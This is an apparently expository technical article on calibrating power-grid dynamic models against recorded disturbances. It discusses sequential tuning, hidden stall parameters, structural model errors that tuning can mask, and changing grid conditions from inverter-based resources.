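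Developers have continued to automate calibration anyway. Etingov (2026) presented the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's current tool, which replaces manual tuning by running the playback, sensitivity analysis and Bayesian calibration automatically.

The same laboratory's results from 2016 help to explain why. Diao (2016), in *Calibration of Stability Model Parameters using EnKF*, reports the errors for the hydroelectric unit before and after tuning with a Kalman filter. Both the active-power and the reactive-power error fell on all 12 events. The average active-power error fell from 0.81 to 0.13 megawatts, and the average reactive-power error fell from 10.5 to 0.5 megavars. Li, Diao and colleagues (2018), in *An Innovative Software Tool Suite for Power Plant Model Validation*, took improvement on all 12 events as a sign that the algorithm is robust. The strength of that evidence depends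 on how many events the team tuned on, and Diao doesn't separate those events from the rest. The other 11 events were successful predictions if the team tuned on only one, but if it tuned on all 12, the results show only that the model fits its tuning data very well.

Quint and Ramasubramanian also mention a clearer success, a large thermal plant whose calibrated model matched dozens of later events. For disturbance-based work, they require the engineer to know that the model's structure is correct, understand the plant's controls, and have many events that include both voltage and frequency deviations. They strongly prefer measurements at the generator's own terminals, including the field circuit. The Seattle teams had only recordings from beyond the transformer.

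### Tuning on one event at a time

General Electric's engineers later used the Seattle data to test their own tool. *Towards a Commercial-grade Tool for Disturbance-based Model Validation and Calibration* (Srinivasan, Parashar and colleagues, 2018) describes the tool's method as nonlinear least squares. According to *PhasorAnalytics* (Wang and Srinivasan, 2018), one design goal was to avoid changing any parameter that might already be right.

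Wang, Menon and colleagues tuned a generator model on each event in turn and ran each tuned version on all the other events. These versions did not reproduce the other events very well. General Electric's *Power system model parameter conditioning tool*, a patent from the same project, attributes this to different events determining different parameters. An engineer who tunes on event A leaves some of the parameters that matter for event B at their old values, and the errors in those values show up when the model is run on B.

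The team's remedy was sequential tuning. They fitted the model to one event at a time, starting each fit from the previous result and carrying forward some information about what the earlier events had determined. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for the gas unit, summed where a row covers more than one event. The team states no units, so the errors can only be compared within a row. The last column is for the more accurate of two versions of the method.

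| Error | True parameters | Default parameters | Tuned in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive power, all 12 events | 2.9 | 9,616 | 21.5 |
| Active power, the 10 events other than 5 and 7 | 2.6 | 17.4 | 3.1 |
| Active power, event 5 | 4.15 | 3.10 | 3.72 |
| Active power, event 7 | 20.49 | 14.68 | 19.25 |

Sequential tuning removed more than 99 percent of the reactive-power error and, on 10 of the 12 events, more than four fifths of the active-power error. So a single set of parameters can fit nearly all of these events, although tuning on one event at a time had failed to find it. The team did not set aside any events as a test, so these results only show how well the model fits events it was tuned on.

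The fitted parameters also sometimes gave lower errors than the true ones. On event 9, the tuned model's active-power error was 0.83, compared with 1.14 for the true parameters. Wang, Menon and colleagues also report a value labelled "delta p" for each version of the method, 16.0 for the version that matched the recordings better and 12.2 for the other. This is probably the distance from the true parameters. If so, the version that matched the recordings better had parameters further from the true ones.

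### What happened on events 5 and 7?

The last two rows of the table show a surprising result for events 5 and 7, where the true parameters gave a larger active-power error than the faulty defaults.

A change in how the plant was running could explain this. Quint and Ramasubramanian warned that certain events might involve different operating modes, although they did not list which. The errors also suggest such a change. With the true parameters, the reactive-power errors on these two events were only 0.13 and 0.92, so the voltage controls seem to be right and the problem is probably in the turbine and its governor. If the plant's operators had set the governor to hold power constant, or the turbine was already at its temperature limit, the unit would barely have responded to a fall in frequency. A model with the correct governor parameters, running in the usual mode, would have raised its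 output, so a default model with a sluggish governor could have come closer by accident.

This is a guess, since GE's team reports the numbers without explaining them. Engineers at a real plant don't have the true values to check against. They would see that tuning had raised the error on event 7 from 14.68 to 19.25, and they might keep adjusting the governor's parameters until event 7 matched. If the cause was a change of mode, they would be making the mistake that Bonneville's engineers avoided at Grand Coulee, and the model would mispredict every event in which the governor was working normally.

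GE later built a check for this into its procedure. Wang, Agrawal and colleagues write that when a simulation doesn't match, the software tries other governor and stabilizer modes before anyone changes a parameter. If one gives a reasonable response, the model may not need calibrating.

### A held-out event at a real plant

GE's engineers also ran a test with recordings from a working power plant in New England. A staged test there in January 2019 had given reference values for the model's parameters. The engineers deliberately corrupted three of these parameters, tuned the model on events A, B and C in sequence, and then tried it on event D, which they had not used for tuning (Wang 2019, *Production Grade MV&C Application V2.0*).

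| Stage | Excitation gain | Excitation time constant (s) | Stabilizer gain | Average error on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted model | 50 | 0.05 | 1 | 18.5 |
| After event A | 124 | 0.045 | 3.4 | 14.2 |
| After event B | 48 | 0.005 | 5 | 16.9 |
| After event C | 93 | 0.005 | 5 | 11.7 |
| Staged test | 170 | 0.01 | 4 | not given |

The tuned model did much better than the corrupted one on the held-out event D, particularly in how reactive power moved and settled after the disturbance. However, this is a single event, and Wang judges the improvement from the curves without giving an error figure.

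The parameters are less reassuring. Wang reports a 78 percent reduction in parameter error, but about four fifths of that came from the time constant, which started at five times its reference value and ended at half of it. The excitation gain changed with each new event, from 50 to 124, then to 48 and then to 93. The other two parameters had the same round values, 0.005 and 5, after both event B and event C, which suggests that they had reached the limits of their allowed ranges.

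Wang suggests that the staged test may have been wrong and that, based on the four events, a gain of 170 might be too large. That is possible, but the lower gain may also have been compensating for errors in the other two parameters. Four events recorded by one PMU are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Behaviour that no past event triggered

Some parts of a load model matter only in a severe disturbance, just as the valve limit matters only when the dip in frequency is large enough. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory used simulations to measure how wrong predictions can be when a model is calibrated only to recordings of mild events.

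*Diffusion Model-based Parameter Estimation in Dynamic Power Systems* (Zhu, Torbunov and colleagues, 2024) estimates 30 influential parameters out of the nearly 200 in a load model developed for the western North American grid. The model lumps thousands of customers into a few groups, including large motors, the small single-phase motors in home air conditioners, electronic equipment, and local generation such as rooftop solar.

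They simulated three short circuits on a standard test grid with 39 buses:

- The ordinary fault was far from the load. The load's voltage fell only to 90 percent of normal.
- The trip fault was closer, and the voltage fell to 65 percent. Electronic equipment in the model starts to disconnect below 80 percent.
- The stall fault was at the load's own connection point, where the voltage went to zero for 44 milliseconds. Air-conditioner motors in the model stall if the voltage stays below 60 percent for 30 milliseconds.

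The team then trained a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to propose load parameters that would explain a given recording. They drew 1,000 parameter sets based on only the ordinary fault and another 1,000 based on all three. They ran the load model with each set and compared its power with the correct curves, measuring error as the sum of the root-mean-square errors in active and reactive power.

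| Parameter sets | Ordinary fault | Trip fault | Stall fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the ordinary fault, average | 0.0010 | 0.044 | 0.797 |
| Fitted to the ordinary fault, best match | 0.00003 | 0.078 | 1.06 |
| Fitted to all three faults, average | 0.0008 | 0.0009 | 0.0038 |

The sets fitted to the ordinary fault reproduced it almost perfectly, but their average error was 44 times larger on the trip fault and nearly 800 times larger on the stall fault. The best match out of the 1,000 was about 30 times more accurate than average on the ordinary fault but less accurate than average on the other two.

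The team also tried a reinforcement-learning method, whose error in matching the ordinary fault was about six times that of the diffusion model. Its parameters were also further from the true values on average, yet it predicted the stall fault far better, with an average error of 0.121 compared with the diffusion model's 0.797. Among these methods, a closer fit to the ordinary fault did not reliably mean a better prediction of the stall fault.

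The stall parameters show most clearly what went wrong. Once an air conditioner's motor has stalled, the load model treats it as a simple electrical resistance and reactance:

$$P=\frac{V^2}{R_{\text{stall}}},\qquad Q=-\frac{V^2}{X_{\text{stall}}}$$

Here $V$ is the voltage, and $P$ and $Q$ are the motor's active and reactive power. While the motor is running, the model uses different equations, which do not contain $R_{\text{stall}}$ or $X_{\text{stall}}$. The sensitivity matrix columns for these two parameters are therefore zero for every recording in which no motor stalls.

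Both parameters matter a great deal once the motors stall. Raising $R_{\text{stall}}$ from 0.08 to 0.12, across the full range the team allowed, cuts the stalled motors' active power by a third. In the test case, only a fifth of the stalled motors could restart when the voltage came back. The rest kept drawing heavy power, so an error in these parameters continued to affect the results long after the fault ended.

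Electronic equipment has a similar hidden parameter. After the voltage recovers, the share of the electronic load that is running is

$$1-(1-f)\,\frac{V_1-V_{\min}}{V_1-V_0}$$

where $V_{\min}$ is the lowest voltage reached, $V_1$ is the voltage at which equipment begins to disconnect, $V_0$ is the voltage at which all of it has disconnected, and $f$ is the fraction of the disconnected equipment that comes back. The formula applies only when $V_{\min}$ is below $V_1$. In a milder dip nothing disconnects, so $f$ has no effect.

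Parameters with offsetting effects made the problem worse. During the ordinary fault, a load with many air conditioners and little electronic equipment behaved almost like a load with the opposite mix. During the stall fault, however, the share of air conditioners affected the result more than any other parameter.

When Zhu and colleagues used all three faults, the average error in the parameters fell from 18.0 to 7.5 percent of their allowed ranges. The two stall parameters became much less uncertain but strongly correlated, because the stall fault determined a combination of the two better than it determined either one. The team thinks separating them would require further constraints.

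They then tested the same parameter sets on 160 new faults with random locations and durations. Of these, 100 were ordinary, 50 tripped electronic loads and 10 stalled motors. The sets fitted to all three faults stayed accurate across the new faults. The sets fitted to the ordinary fault did well on most of the ordinary faults but badly on the faults that stalled motors.

So one example of each kind of behaviour was enough to predict many other faults of the same kinds. However, the conditions were about as favourable as they could be, because the recordings came from the same load model that the team was fitting. Zhu and colleagues leave real PMU data, with its noise and its mismatch to any aggregate model, to future work. They call the 160 new faults out-of-distribution, which is true of their locations and durations. But each fault triggered one of the three kinds of behaviour that the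 team had already used for fitting, so the experiment did not test the model on a fourth kind.

### Tuning on many events together

Most calibration experts would draw the obvious lesson and use more than one event. Wang, Agrawal and colleagues give a short statistical argument for it. Let $x$ be an unknown parameter and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be measurements from two events. If all three follow a joint normal distribution and the measurements are uncorrelated with each other, then

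$$\operatorname{Var}(x\mid y_1,y_2)=\sigma_x^2-\frac{\sigma_{xy_1}^2}{\sigma_{y_1}^2}-\frac{\sigma_{xy_2}^2}{\sigma_{y_2}^2}$$

The left side is the uncertainty about $x$ after both events. On the right, $\sigma_x^2$ is the uncertainty beforehand, $\sigma_{y_1}^2$ and $\sigma_{y_2}^2$ are the variances of the measurements, and $\sigma_{xy_1}$ and $\sigma_{xy_2}$ are their covariances with $x$. Neither event can increase the uncertainty, but if $x$ is a stall resistance and no motor stalls in the second event, $\sigma_{xy_2}$ is zero and that event does not reduce it.

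The most direct way to use several events is simultaneous calibration. Let $E_i(p)$ be the sum of squared errors on event $i$ when the model has parameters $p$. The engineer looks for the values that minimise the total over all $M$ events:

$$\min_p\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}E_i(p)$$

The engineer has to run a separate playback for each event at every step of the search, which takes a lot of computing. An event with large errors can also dominate the total error. At the New England plant, event C accounted for more than four fifths of the overall improvement.

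Sequential calibration deals with events as they arrive. When a new one comes in, the engineer fits it while paying a penalty for moving away from the previous estimate $\hat p$:

$$\min_p\ E_{\text{new}}(p)+(p-\hat p)^{\top}C^{-1}(p-\hat p)$$

*Systems and Methods for Sequential Power System Model Parameter Estimation* (2020), a patent application for the method, bases the penalty on $C$, the covariance matrix of the earlier estimates. The better past events have determined a combination of parameters, the larger the penalty for changing it. In the earlier example, fitting the model to a trip with some governors out of service could freely change the split between governor response and load damping, while the penalty kept their sum near 20. The penalty treats the uncertainty as normally distributed, which can be a poor approximation for a nonlinear model.

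In a distributed version, separate computers each tune the model on one event, and a central computer repeatedly reconciles their results. The designers want this version to handle larger systems and tolerate a defective recording.

Wang, Agrawal and colleagues tested the simultaneous and sequential methods on a small simulated grid with four generators. The plant they tuned had 24 parameters, and they created 39 events by placing short circuits of three durations on various lines.

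For the simultaneous test, the team chose 10 varied events and tuned the 5 parameters that the data could determine best. Three of these ended within 1 percent of their true values and one did not move. The fifth, a reactance, started at 1.80 and ended at 1.58, further from its true value of 1.70. The model still matched the 10 events better than before. Some of the untuned parameters were also wrong, and the reactance may have shifted to compensate.

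The sequential test went better. The team set 8 of the 24 parameters wrong by 5 to 25 percent, then calibrated the model on 12 events in five random orders. The best run brought all eight parameters to within about 0.1 percent of their true values. But in two of the orders, the parameters got no closer to their true values after the first event, because the search had become stuck at values that no small change could improve. The team therefore tries several orders and keeps the parameters with the lowest average error across the 12 events.

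A model tuned on events in sequence had a much lower error across 12 events than one tuned only on the first. Wang, Agrawal and colleagues describe single-event tuning as current industry practice, in which an owner hires a testing team, calibrates some parameters and keeps those values for several years.

These tests are good evidence that the algorithms work when the model has the right equations. The team generated the recordings with the same equations that it then tuned, so the tests don't cover models that are missing a component.

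### Choosing the events

A PMU may record hundreds of events, most of them similar. According to General Electric's patent, the search may never converge if engineers use hundreds of events without selecting among them. The patent proposes grouping similar events and keeping the most characteristic ones. In the patent application on sequential calibration, software codes each event as a string of ones and zeros that record features such as its peak, settling time and how quickly its oscillations die away. The software then computes the Tanimoto coefficient of two events, which is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If two events share four features and each has one more of its own, the coefficient is 4/6, or about 0.67. The software discards a later event that is too similar to one it already has.

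Selecting events by the shape of their curves is quick, but it can discard useful ones. A plant trip with all governors working and another with 60 percent of them working may produce similarly shaped curves. A filter might discard one as a near-duplicate, although both are needed to separate load damping from governor response.

A better criterion is what an event reveals about the parameters, and General Electric's patent moves in this direction too. For each event it works out the null space $\mathcal N_i$, which contains the combinations of parameter changes that have no effect on that event's recording. Near the current parameter values, the combinations that a whole library of events leaves undetermined are those that lie in every one of the null spaces:

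$$\mathcal N_{\text{library}}=\mathcal N_1\cap\mathcal N_2\cap\dots\cap\mathcal N_M$$

A new event makes more parameters identifiable only if it shrinks this intersection, though it can reduce the effect of noise either way. Another ordinary fault would not help identify the stall resistance, but a single fault that stalls motors would begin to constrain it.

Wang, Agrawal and colleagues expect a calibrated model to respond accurately to a new event that resembles the ones chosen for calibration. They warn that with a limited library of events the method could still fail "when a characteristically unique event happens", and they expect it to become more robust as the library grows more diverse. That seems right for disturbances that occur every few years. But if a utility has never recorded a fault deep enough to stall its customers' air conditioners, a selection algorithm has no such event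 to choose.

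## Errors in a model's structure that tuning can hide

In the Brookhaven experiment, the load model had equations for stalled motors but the wrong values for the stall parameters. If the equations are missing or wrong, the model has a structural error, which no choice of parameters can remove. Tuning can still hide the error, because it will change a correct parameter to an incorrect value if that brings the computed curves closer to the recording.

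### A machine with friction

The simplest demonstration has a single parameter. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied an imaginary machine that turns effort $x$ into work $y$. Their model is $y=\beta x$, where $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency. The real machine also loses some work to friction, and the loss grows with effort:

$$\zeta(x)=\frac{0.65\,x}{1+0.05\,x}$$

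In *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, O'Hagan (2016) fits a frictionless model of a machine to noisy observations. The machine's true efficiency, $\beta$, is 0.65, which it approaches when the effort is small. With 11 observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate of $\beta$ is 0.562, with a standard error of 0.029. With 91 observations, it is 0.571, with a standard error of 0.012. The true value is three standard errors from the first estimate and more than six from the second, so the extra data only narrowed the uncertainty around a wrong value.

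The incorrect estimate also depends on the range of efforts the data cover. With unlimited data, it converges to 0.605 for efforts up to 2, 0.565 for efforts up to 4, and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. Someone with data from all three ranges could notice that the estimates disagree, but data from only one range would show a good fit.

The table compares the real machine with two versions of the model, one with the true efficiency and one tuned on efforts up to 4.

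| Effort | Actual work | Model with true efficiency (0.65) | Tuned model (0.565) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.95 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.90 | 3.39 |

At an effort of 3, the low efficiency makes up for the missing friction almost exactly. At 6, it makes up for only part of the friction, and the tuned model's prediction is 13 percent too high. That is still closer than the prediction with the true efficiency, so tuning a wrong model can improve predictions even somewhat outside the data. But at an effort of 1, where there is little friction to make up for, the true efficiency gives the better prediction.

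The sensitivity matrix $J$ shows how this works in a model with many parameters. Let $\delta$ be the list of differences between reality and the model when every parameter has its true value. If the differences are small and all measurements have equal weight, tuning shifts the parameters by

$$\Delta p=(J^{\top}J)^{-1}J^{\top}\delta$$

and leaves a mismatch of $\delta-J\,\Delta p$. The mismatch is zero if the missing physics affects the recording in exactly the same way as some change in the parameters. For a new event, the prediction error is $\delta_{\text{new}}-J_{\text{new}}\,\Delta p$, which is small only if the two effects still offset each other under the new conditions. For the machine, $\Delta p$ is $-0.085$. At an effort of 6, friction removes 0.90 units of work but the lower efficiency removes only 0.51, which leaves the error of 0.39 in the table.

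O'Hagan's second example is closer to a planner's problem, because it involves predicting a peak from the start of a transient. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools, and the model has the wrong equation for the cooling. O'Hagan fitted it to 91 observations from the first unit of time. The fitted curve stays within about 4 percent of the true temperature over that period, but it peaks at 19.4 at time 5.0, while the true peak is 12.2 at time 2.2. The predicted peak temperature and its timing are each wrong by about five standard errors or more.

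### Adding a term for what the model leaves out

Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 2001 that modellers should include the structural error in the equation they fit:

$$z_i=\eta(x_i,\theta)+\delta(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $z_i$ is a measurement taken under conditions $x_i$, $\eta$ is the model's output with parameters $\theta$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement noise. The discrepancy term $\delta(x_i)$ is the difference between reality and the model under those conditions, which ordinary calibration assumes is zero.

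Nobody knows the discrepancy in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan treated it as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. Their version favours smooth curves centred on zero and assumes nothing else about their shape.

The data determine only the sum $\eta+\delta$. For any value of $\theta$, the discrepancy $\delta(x)=\zeta(x)-\eta(x,\theta)$ makes the sum match reality exactly. At an effort of 4, the real machine produces 2.17 units of work. An efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of $-0.43$ gives this value, as does an efficiency of 0.50 with a discrepancy of $+0.17$. Even unlimited measurements at efforts up to 4 would determine only the sum at each point in that range, not how to divide it between $\eta$ and $\delta$.

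For predictions within the range of the data, the division doesn't matter. O'Hagan found that with the discrepancy term added, predictions at an effort of 1.5 were good and improved with more data. The estimate of the efficiency became much less certain, which is better than false confidence, but it still missed the true value. Far outside the data, the Gaussian process has no information about the discrepancy. Its mean estimate returns to zero, so the prediction comes from the tuned model alone, with a wide error band that may still be too narrow.

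To do better, the modeller needs knowledge from outside the data. In the machine's case, an engineer who knows about friction can require the discrepancy to be zero at zero effort and to become more negative as effort rises. O'Hagan argues that such knowledge improves the chance of finding the true efficiency, and that predictions beyond the range of the data need even more of it, because the engineer must also know how the discrepancy behaves there. *Bayesian model-data comparison incorporating theoretical uncertainties* (2025) applies the same idea to a falling ball and to heavy-ion collisions, using physicists' rough knowledge of where their theory is more or less reliable. Grid engineers often have such knowledge too. For example, they may know that a load model is adequate for shallow voltage dips and gets worse as the dips deepen, even if they can't say by how much.

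### Reservoir models that matched the past

Oil companies have a similar problem to grid planners. They tune a model of an underground reservoir to its past production, which they call history matching, and then use it to forecast production. Tabassum Tinni (2020) writes in *Forecasting errors from history matched reservoir models* that the industry generally assumes a better fit to the past means a better forecast.

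Carter, Ballester and colleagues (2006), in *Our calibrated model has poor predictive value*, tested that assumption on a simulated reservoir with a geological fault running through it. The only three unknowns were the displacement of the fault and the permeability of the good and the poor sand (*History matching with probabilistic emulators and active learning*, 2020). Some models matched the production history but forecast poorly, even though their equations were exactly right, because errors in their parameters offset each other. When Carter and colleagues introduced a small modelling error, they could no longer find any model with useful predictive power. They also found no way to tell which matched models would predict well.

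Other underground models have done better. *Direct comparison of numerical simulations and experiments of CO2 injection and migration* (2023) tuned three models to a laboratory experiment in which carbon dioxide moved through a tank of layered sand. The team then used the models to simulate a much longer injection in the same tank. This second experiment had trapped a column of gas in the fault that the tuned models could not reproduce, so the team first changed one property of the sand there, which the first experiment hadn't directly involved. After that change, all three models agreed well with the result. The rest of the calibration transferred, but this was not a pure prediction, since the team had looked at the second experiment before making the change.

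### The western load model

In the 1980s, grid planners in western North America modelled customers' demand as static, meaning that the power drawn at any instant depends only on the voltage at that instant. They added motors to their models after the western outages of July and August 1996.

*An interim dynamic induction motor model for stability studies in the WSCC* (Pereira, Kosterev and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting load model, which kept utilities' existing static data for about 80 percent of the load and represented about 20 percent as induction motors with default parameters. Planners used the same 20 percent in every season. The model was meant to reproduce the two outages and an August 2000 oscillation, and to meet an immediate need to determine how much power the lines between Oregon and California could safely carry. For that purpose, it mainly had to get the damping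 of slow power swings right.

The interim model was ineffective at capturing a different kind of event, delayed voltage recovery, according to *Mathematical representation of the WECC composite load model* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2019). After a short circuit, voltage normally recovers as soon as protective equipment disconnects the faulty line. In a delayed recovery, as PNNL (2015) defines it, voltage stays far below normal for several seconds after the fault is gone. The probable cause is stalled motors, especially in home air conditioners, whose heavy current holds the voltage down.

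The model's structure explains why. Most of its static load drew active power in proportion to voltage and reactive power in proportion to the square of voltage. At 70 percent voltage, such a load draws 70 percent of its normal active power and 49 percent of its normal reactive power, which helps the voltage recover. Stalled air conditioners hinder that recovery, and the model had no equations for them. According to Kosterev (2015), the model also connected its motors directly to the high-voltage grid. Real motors are at the far end of a transformer and a distribution line, where the voltage can be considerably lower, so they are more likely to stall.

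An engineer could probably have slowed the simulated recovery by raising the share of motors above 20 percent to make up for the missing component. But that would also have changed the damping of power swings in another kind of event, and the model was supposed to match that damping too.

The industry already knew about the missing behaviour. Engineers had recorded delayed voltage recovery in southern California, Florida and Atlanta in the 1980s and 1990s, and a 1992 paper had blamed stalled air conditioners. So the interim model's failure does not show that planners lacked the relevant recordings. They had built the model for a different problem and called it "interim", and it predicted poorly outside that problem.

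The interim model was replaced by the composite load model, which Zhu and colleagues later used in the Brookhaven experiment. The composite model includes motors that can stall, and it adds a transformer and distribution line between the grid and the customers. This was the missing structure, but planners did not use all of it at first. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2015) reports that western utilities had been using the composite model to set operating limits since 2014 with the stalling of air conditioners disabled. According to MEPPI (2016), an engineering firm, they disabled it by setting the time that voltage must stay low before motors stall to a very high value, such as 9999 seconds (nearly three hours). The laboratory describes this as a way for utilities to gain experience with the new model, and says that planners often tested long-term investments with stalling enabled.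 But studies with stalling disabled could not predict delayed recovery, the same limitation the interim model had.

With stalling enabled, the model produces the missing behaviour. WECC (2024), the organisation that coordinates reliability in the West, describes a simulated line fault in which voltage stays low for 5 to 10 seconds before it begins to rise. The equations can therefore represent such an event, but a simulation alone can't show whether the depth and duration of the voltage dip are right.

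The composite model has structural errors of its own. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *A Reference Implementation of WECC Composite Load Model in Matlab and GridPACK*, point out that its air-conditioner motor represents only units with reciprocating compressors, while most new units have scroll compressors, electronic drives or both, and behave quite differently. A single aggregate motor also poorly represents motors and electronic devices that share a substation but stall or disconnect at different times. Models of solar and battery plants that omit fast controls have structural errors too. If a utility tunes the composite model to a recording from a neighbourhood with new air conditioners, it will get parameters for the older type, which may still match the recording very well.

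### Errors that playback does not show

Engineers usually tune this load model by playback, which keeps the voltage the same whatever parameters they try. In a simulation of the whole grid, the load's power affects the voltage, which in turn affects the load.

A simple calculation shows how this feedback can change an error. Suppose that in playback the model draws $e$ megavars too much reactive power. In the whole-grid simulation, each extra megavar lowers the voltage by $s$, and each unit of voltage lost reduces the load's reactive power by $k$. The total error $E$ then satisfies $E=e-ksE$, so

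$$E=\frac{e}{1+ks}$$

For the static loads in the interim model, $k$ is positive, so the feedback shrinks the error. But Huang and colleagues describe a range of low voltages in which an air-conditioner motor that is still running draws more power as voltage falls, which lowers the voltage further. In that range $k$ is negative. The error doubles when $ks$ is $-0.5$ and grows without limit as $ks$ approaches $-1$.

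Woo, Paduani and colleagues (2026), in *Reinsertion-Aware Parameter Estimation of the WECC Composite Load Model*, used simulations to measure the difference between playback and whole-grid errors. They tuned 50 of the load model's more than 130 parameters to a single short circuit, using four playback methods with different search algorithms. They then put each tuned model back into a standard 118-bus test grid, repeated the fault, and simulated three faults at other buses.

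In test A, the true load was a composite load model, so the tuned models had the right equations. In test B, the true load was a detailed simulation of local distribution networks, each with 91 load points and a varying mix of equipment, which a single composite model can only approximate. In both tests, all four methods matched the recording almost perfectly in playback. The table gives their errors in reactive power after the tuned models were put back into the grid, for a load of about 56 megawatts. The last column averages the errors Woo and colleagues give for the three new faults.

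| Tuning method | Test A, same fault (megavars) | Test B, same fault | Test B, three new faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playback, particle swarm | 0.84 | 3.15 | 2.36 |
| Playback, genetic algorithm | 5.60 | 5.78 | 4.48 |
| Playback, evolution strategy | 2.77 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| Playback, nonlinear least squares | 1.23 | 8.19 | 6.98 |
| With a small grid model in the loop | 0.63 | 1.13 | 2.40 |

Playback errors barely revealed these differences. In test A, the evolution strategy had by far the smallest playback error, about $10^{-7}$, but the second-largest reactive-power error in the grid. Nonlinear least squares did fairly well with the correct equations but was the worst method when the equations were only approximate.

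The whole-grid simulation revealed errors that the playback score did not. Woo and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing feedback, but that is probably not the whole explanation. If a load model reproduces the recorded power exactly when it receives the recorded voltage, the recorded curves are also a solution for the whole grid, and repeating the same fault should reproduce them. Feedback can only enlarge an existing error, and an error of $10^{-7}$ would have to grow about ten-million-fold to explain the gap. Something that the playback score left out may have contributed. For example, the team excluded the samples around the start and end of the fault, when small differences could decide how motors behave afterwards.

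Their remedy, in the table's last row, is to connect the load model during tuning to a very small model of the surrounding grid, with one generator, one line and five adjustable parameters. The load model then affects the simulated voltage, so the engineer can score it on voltage as well as power. The team kept the grid model small because tuning a more flexible one could compensate for errors in the load model.

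On the fault used for tuning in test B, this method cut the errors in active power, reactive power and voltage by 73, 64 and 62 percent compared with the best playback result for each. The paper also reports average improvements of 34, 19 and 22 percent across all four faults, but these include the fault used for tuning. On the three new faults alone, the method was only about 6 percent better than the particle swarm in active power and slightly worse in reactive power. Its advantage on new faults was clearer in test A, where the model had the right equations. The method takes about 12 hours, compared with 2 to 6 for playback, and the team has not yet tried it on field recordings.

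The accuracy of the parameters was a poor guide to performance. In test A, the new method had the best overall results in the grid but the largest average parameter error, 21.3 percent of the allowed ranges, compared with 17.4 percent for the evolution strategy. It estimated that one of the model's three types of large motor made up 49 percent of the load, when the true share was 26 percent, and it greatly underestimated the shares of the other two. But its estimates of stall resistance and reactance were within about 6 percent of the true values, presumably because the fault was severe enough to stall motors.

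### Inertia estimates that absorb network errors

The error can also be in the model of the surrounding grid. If engineers fix line resistances and reactances at wrong values, their estimates of the generators' parameters shift to compensate.

Tuning a generator's inertia can hide an error in the network model. Just after a sudden increase in demand, a generator slows at a rate proportional to the extra power it supplies divided by its inertia. The network determines how generators share that extra power. Suppose a generator with an inertia of 5 supplies 30 percent of the increase, but a wrong line reactance makes the model give it 33 percent. To reproduce the recorded slowing, the engineer has to raise the inertia to 5.5. Then another line goes out of service, and the generator's true share becomes 40 percent. If the model happens to get this new share right, the inertia of 5.5 no longer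 offsets an error, and the model underestimates the slowing by 9 percent.

Albustami and colleagues measured this bias on their nine-bus grid. When they fixed the network at its slightly wrong nominal values, the error in inertia was 9.6 percent on average and 16.7 percent at worst, and the error in damping averaged 12.6 percent. In the joint estimate, the average error in inertia was 0.7 percent.

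The nominal inertia values available before tuning were within about 3 percent of the truth, so tuning with the wrong network roughly tripled their error. In both the joint and the separate estimates, the team had also allowed for structural error by increasing the assumed measurement noise. This crude form of discrepancy term did not prevent the bias, because it widens the uncertainty without representing how a wrong reactance changes the curves.

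Albustami and colleagues expect a model with such compensating errors to fit past data but fail when the network's layout or loading changes, though they did not test this. On a real grid, jointly estimated parameters could also compensate for errors in the parts of the model still treated as known.

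## New operating conditions and new equipment

A grid model can also go out of date. Its equations and parameters may have been right when engineers tuned it, but it no longer matches the grid after a coal plant closes, a solar farm opens or a manufacturer installs new software at a wind farm.

Closing conventional plants removes inertia. When a plant trips, the energy stored in the remaining spinning machines limits how fast frequency falls. If nothing else responds, the initial rate is

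$$\frac{df}{dt}=-\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ the lost generation in megawatts and $E$ the stored energy in megawatt-seconds. In November 2021 the Hawaiian island of Kauaʻi lost 26.1 megawatts from one plant, and the machines still running stored only about 58 megawatt-seconds. The formula gives a fall of 13.5 Hz per second. Frequency would have reached 59.2 Hz, where relays start to disconnect customers, in about 60 milliseconds, long before a governor could act.

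Hoke, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *Field Verification of Grid-Forming Inverter-Based Power Plant Performance for Transmission System Reliability* that the frequency actually fell at about 2.7 Hz per second, excluding the distorted first milliseconds and a fast oscillation on top of the fall. The island's battery plants had raised their output within about 50 milliseconds. A model with the correct inertia but no battery controls would have been wrong by a factor of five.

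Some grid operators are deliberately moving into new conditions. Britain's operator, for example, wants to lower the minimum inertia it keeps on the system. An independent review published by the energy regulator Ofgem, *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, called the general approach sound but found that the supporting study used a simplified frequency model and lacked detailed validation.

Solar farms, batteries and many wind farms connect through inverters, power electronics that produce alternating current. An inverter has no heavy rotor, so its behaviour in the first fraction of a second after a disturbance depends mostly on software, and a firmware update can change that behaviour. Quint stresses in *IBR Modeling Update* that models need to match the equipment installed in the field.

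Having fewer spinning generators also weakens support for voltage. Engineers often describe the strength of the grid at a plant by the short-circuit ratio, which is the power that would flow into a short circuit there divided by the plant's rating. Where the ratio is low, the plant's own current noticeably changes the voltage that its controls measure. At one of Kauaʻi's battery plants, the ratio fell from 3.4 to 2.6 when the generator tripped.

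Grid events often surprise operators because nobody had simulated them, or because engineers had simulated them with settings that the real plants didn't have, so a surprise doesn't always mean that the model made a wrong prediction.

### What the simplified models leave out

Most studies of large grids use positive-sequence models. A transmission line carries alternating current on three conductors, and as long as the three are balanced, one voltage and one angle describe them all:

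$$v(t)=\sqrt2\,V(t)\cos\bigl(\omega_0t+\theta(t)\bigr)$$

The model computes only $V$ and $\theta$, which usually change slowly, and doesn't trace the 60 Hz wave itself, so it can take steps of a few milliseconds and cover half a continent. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) model computes the wave on every conductor, typically in steps of tens of microseconds.

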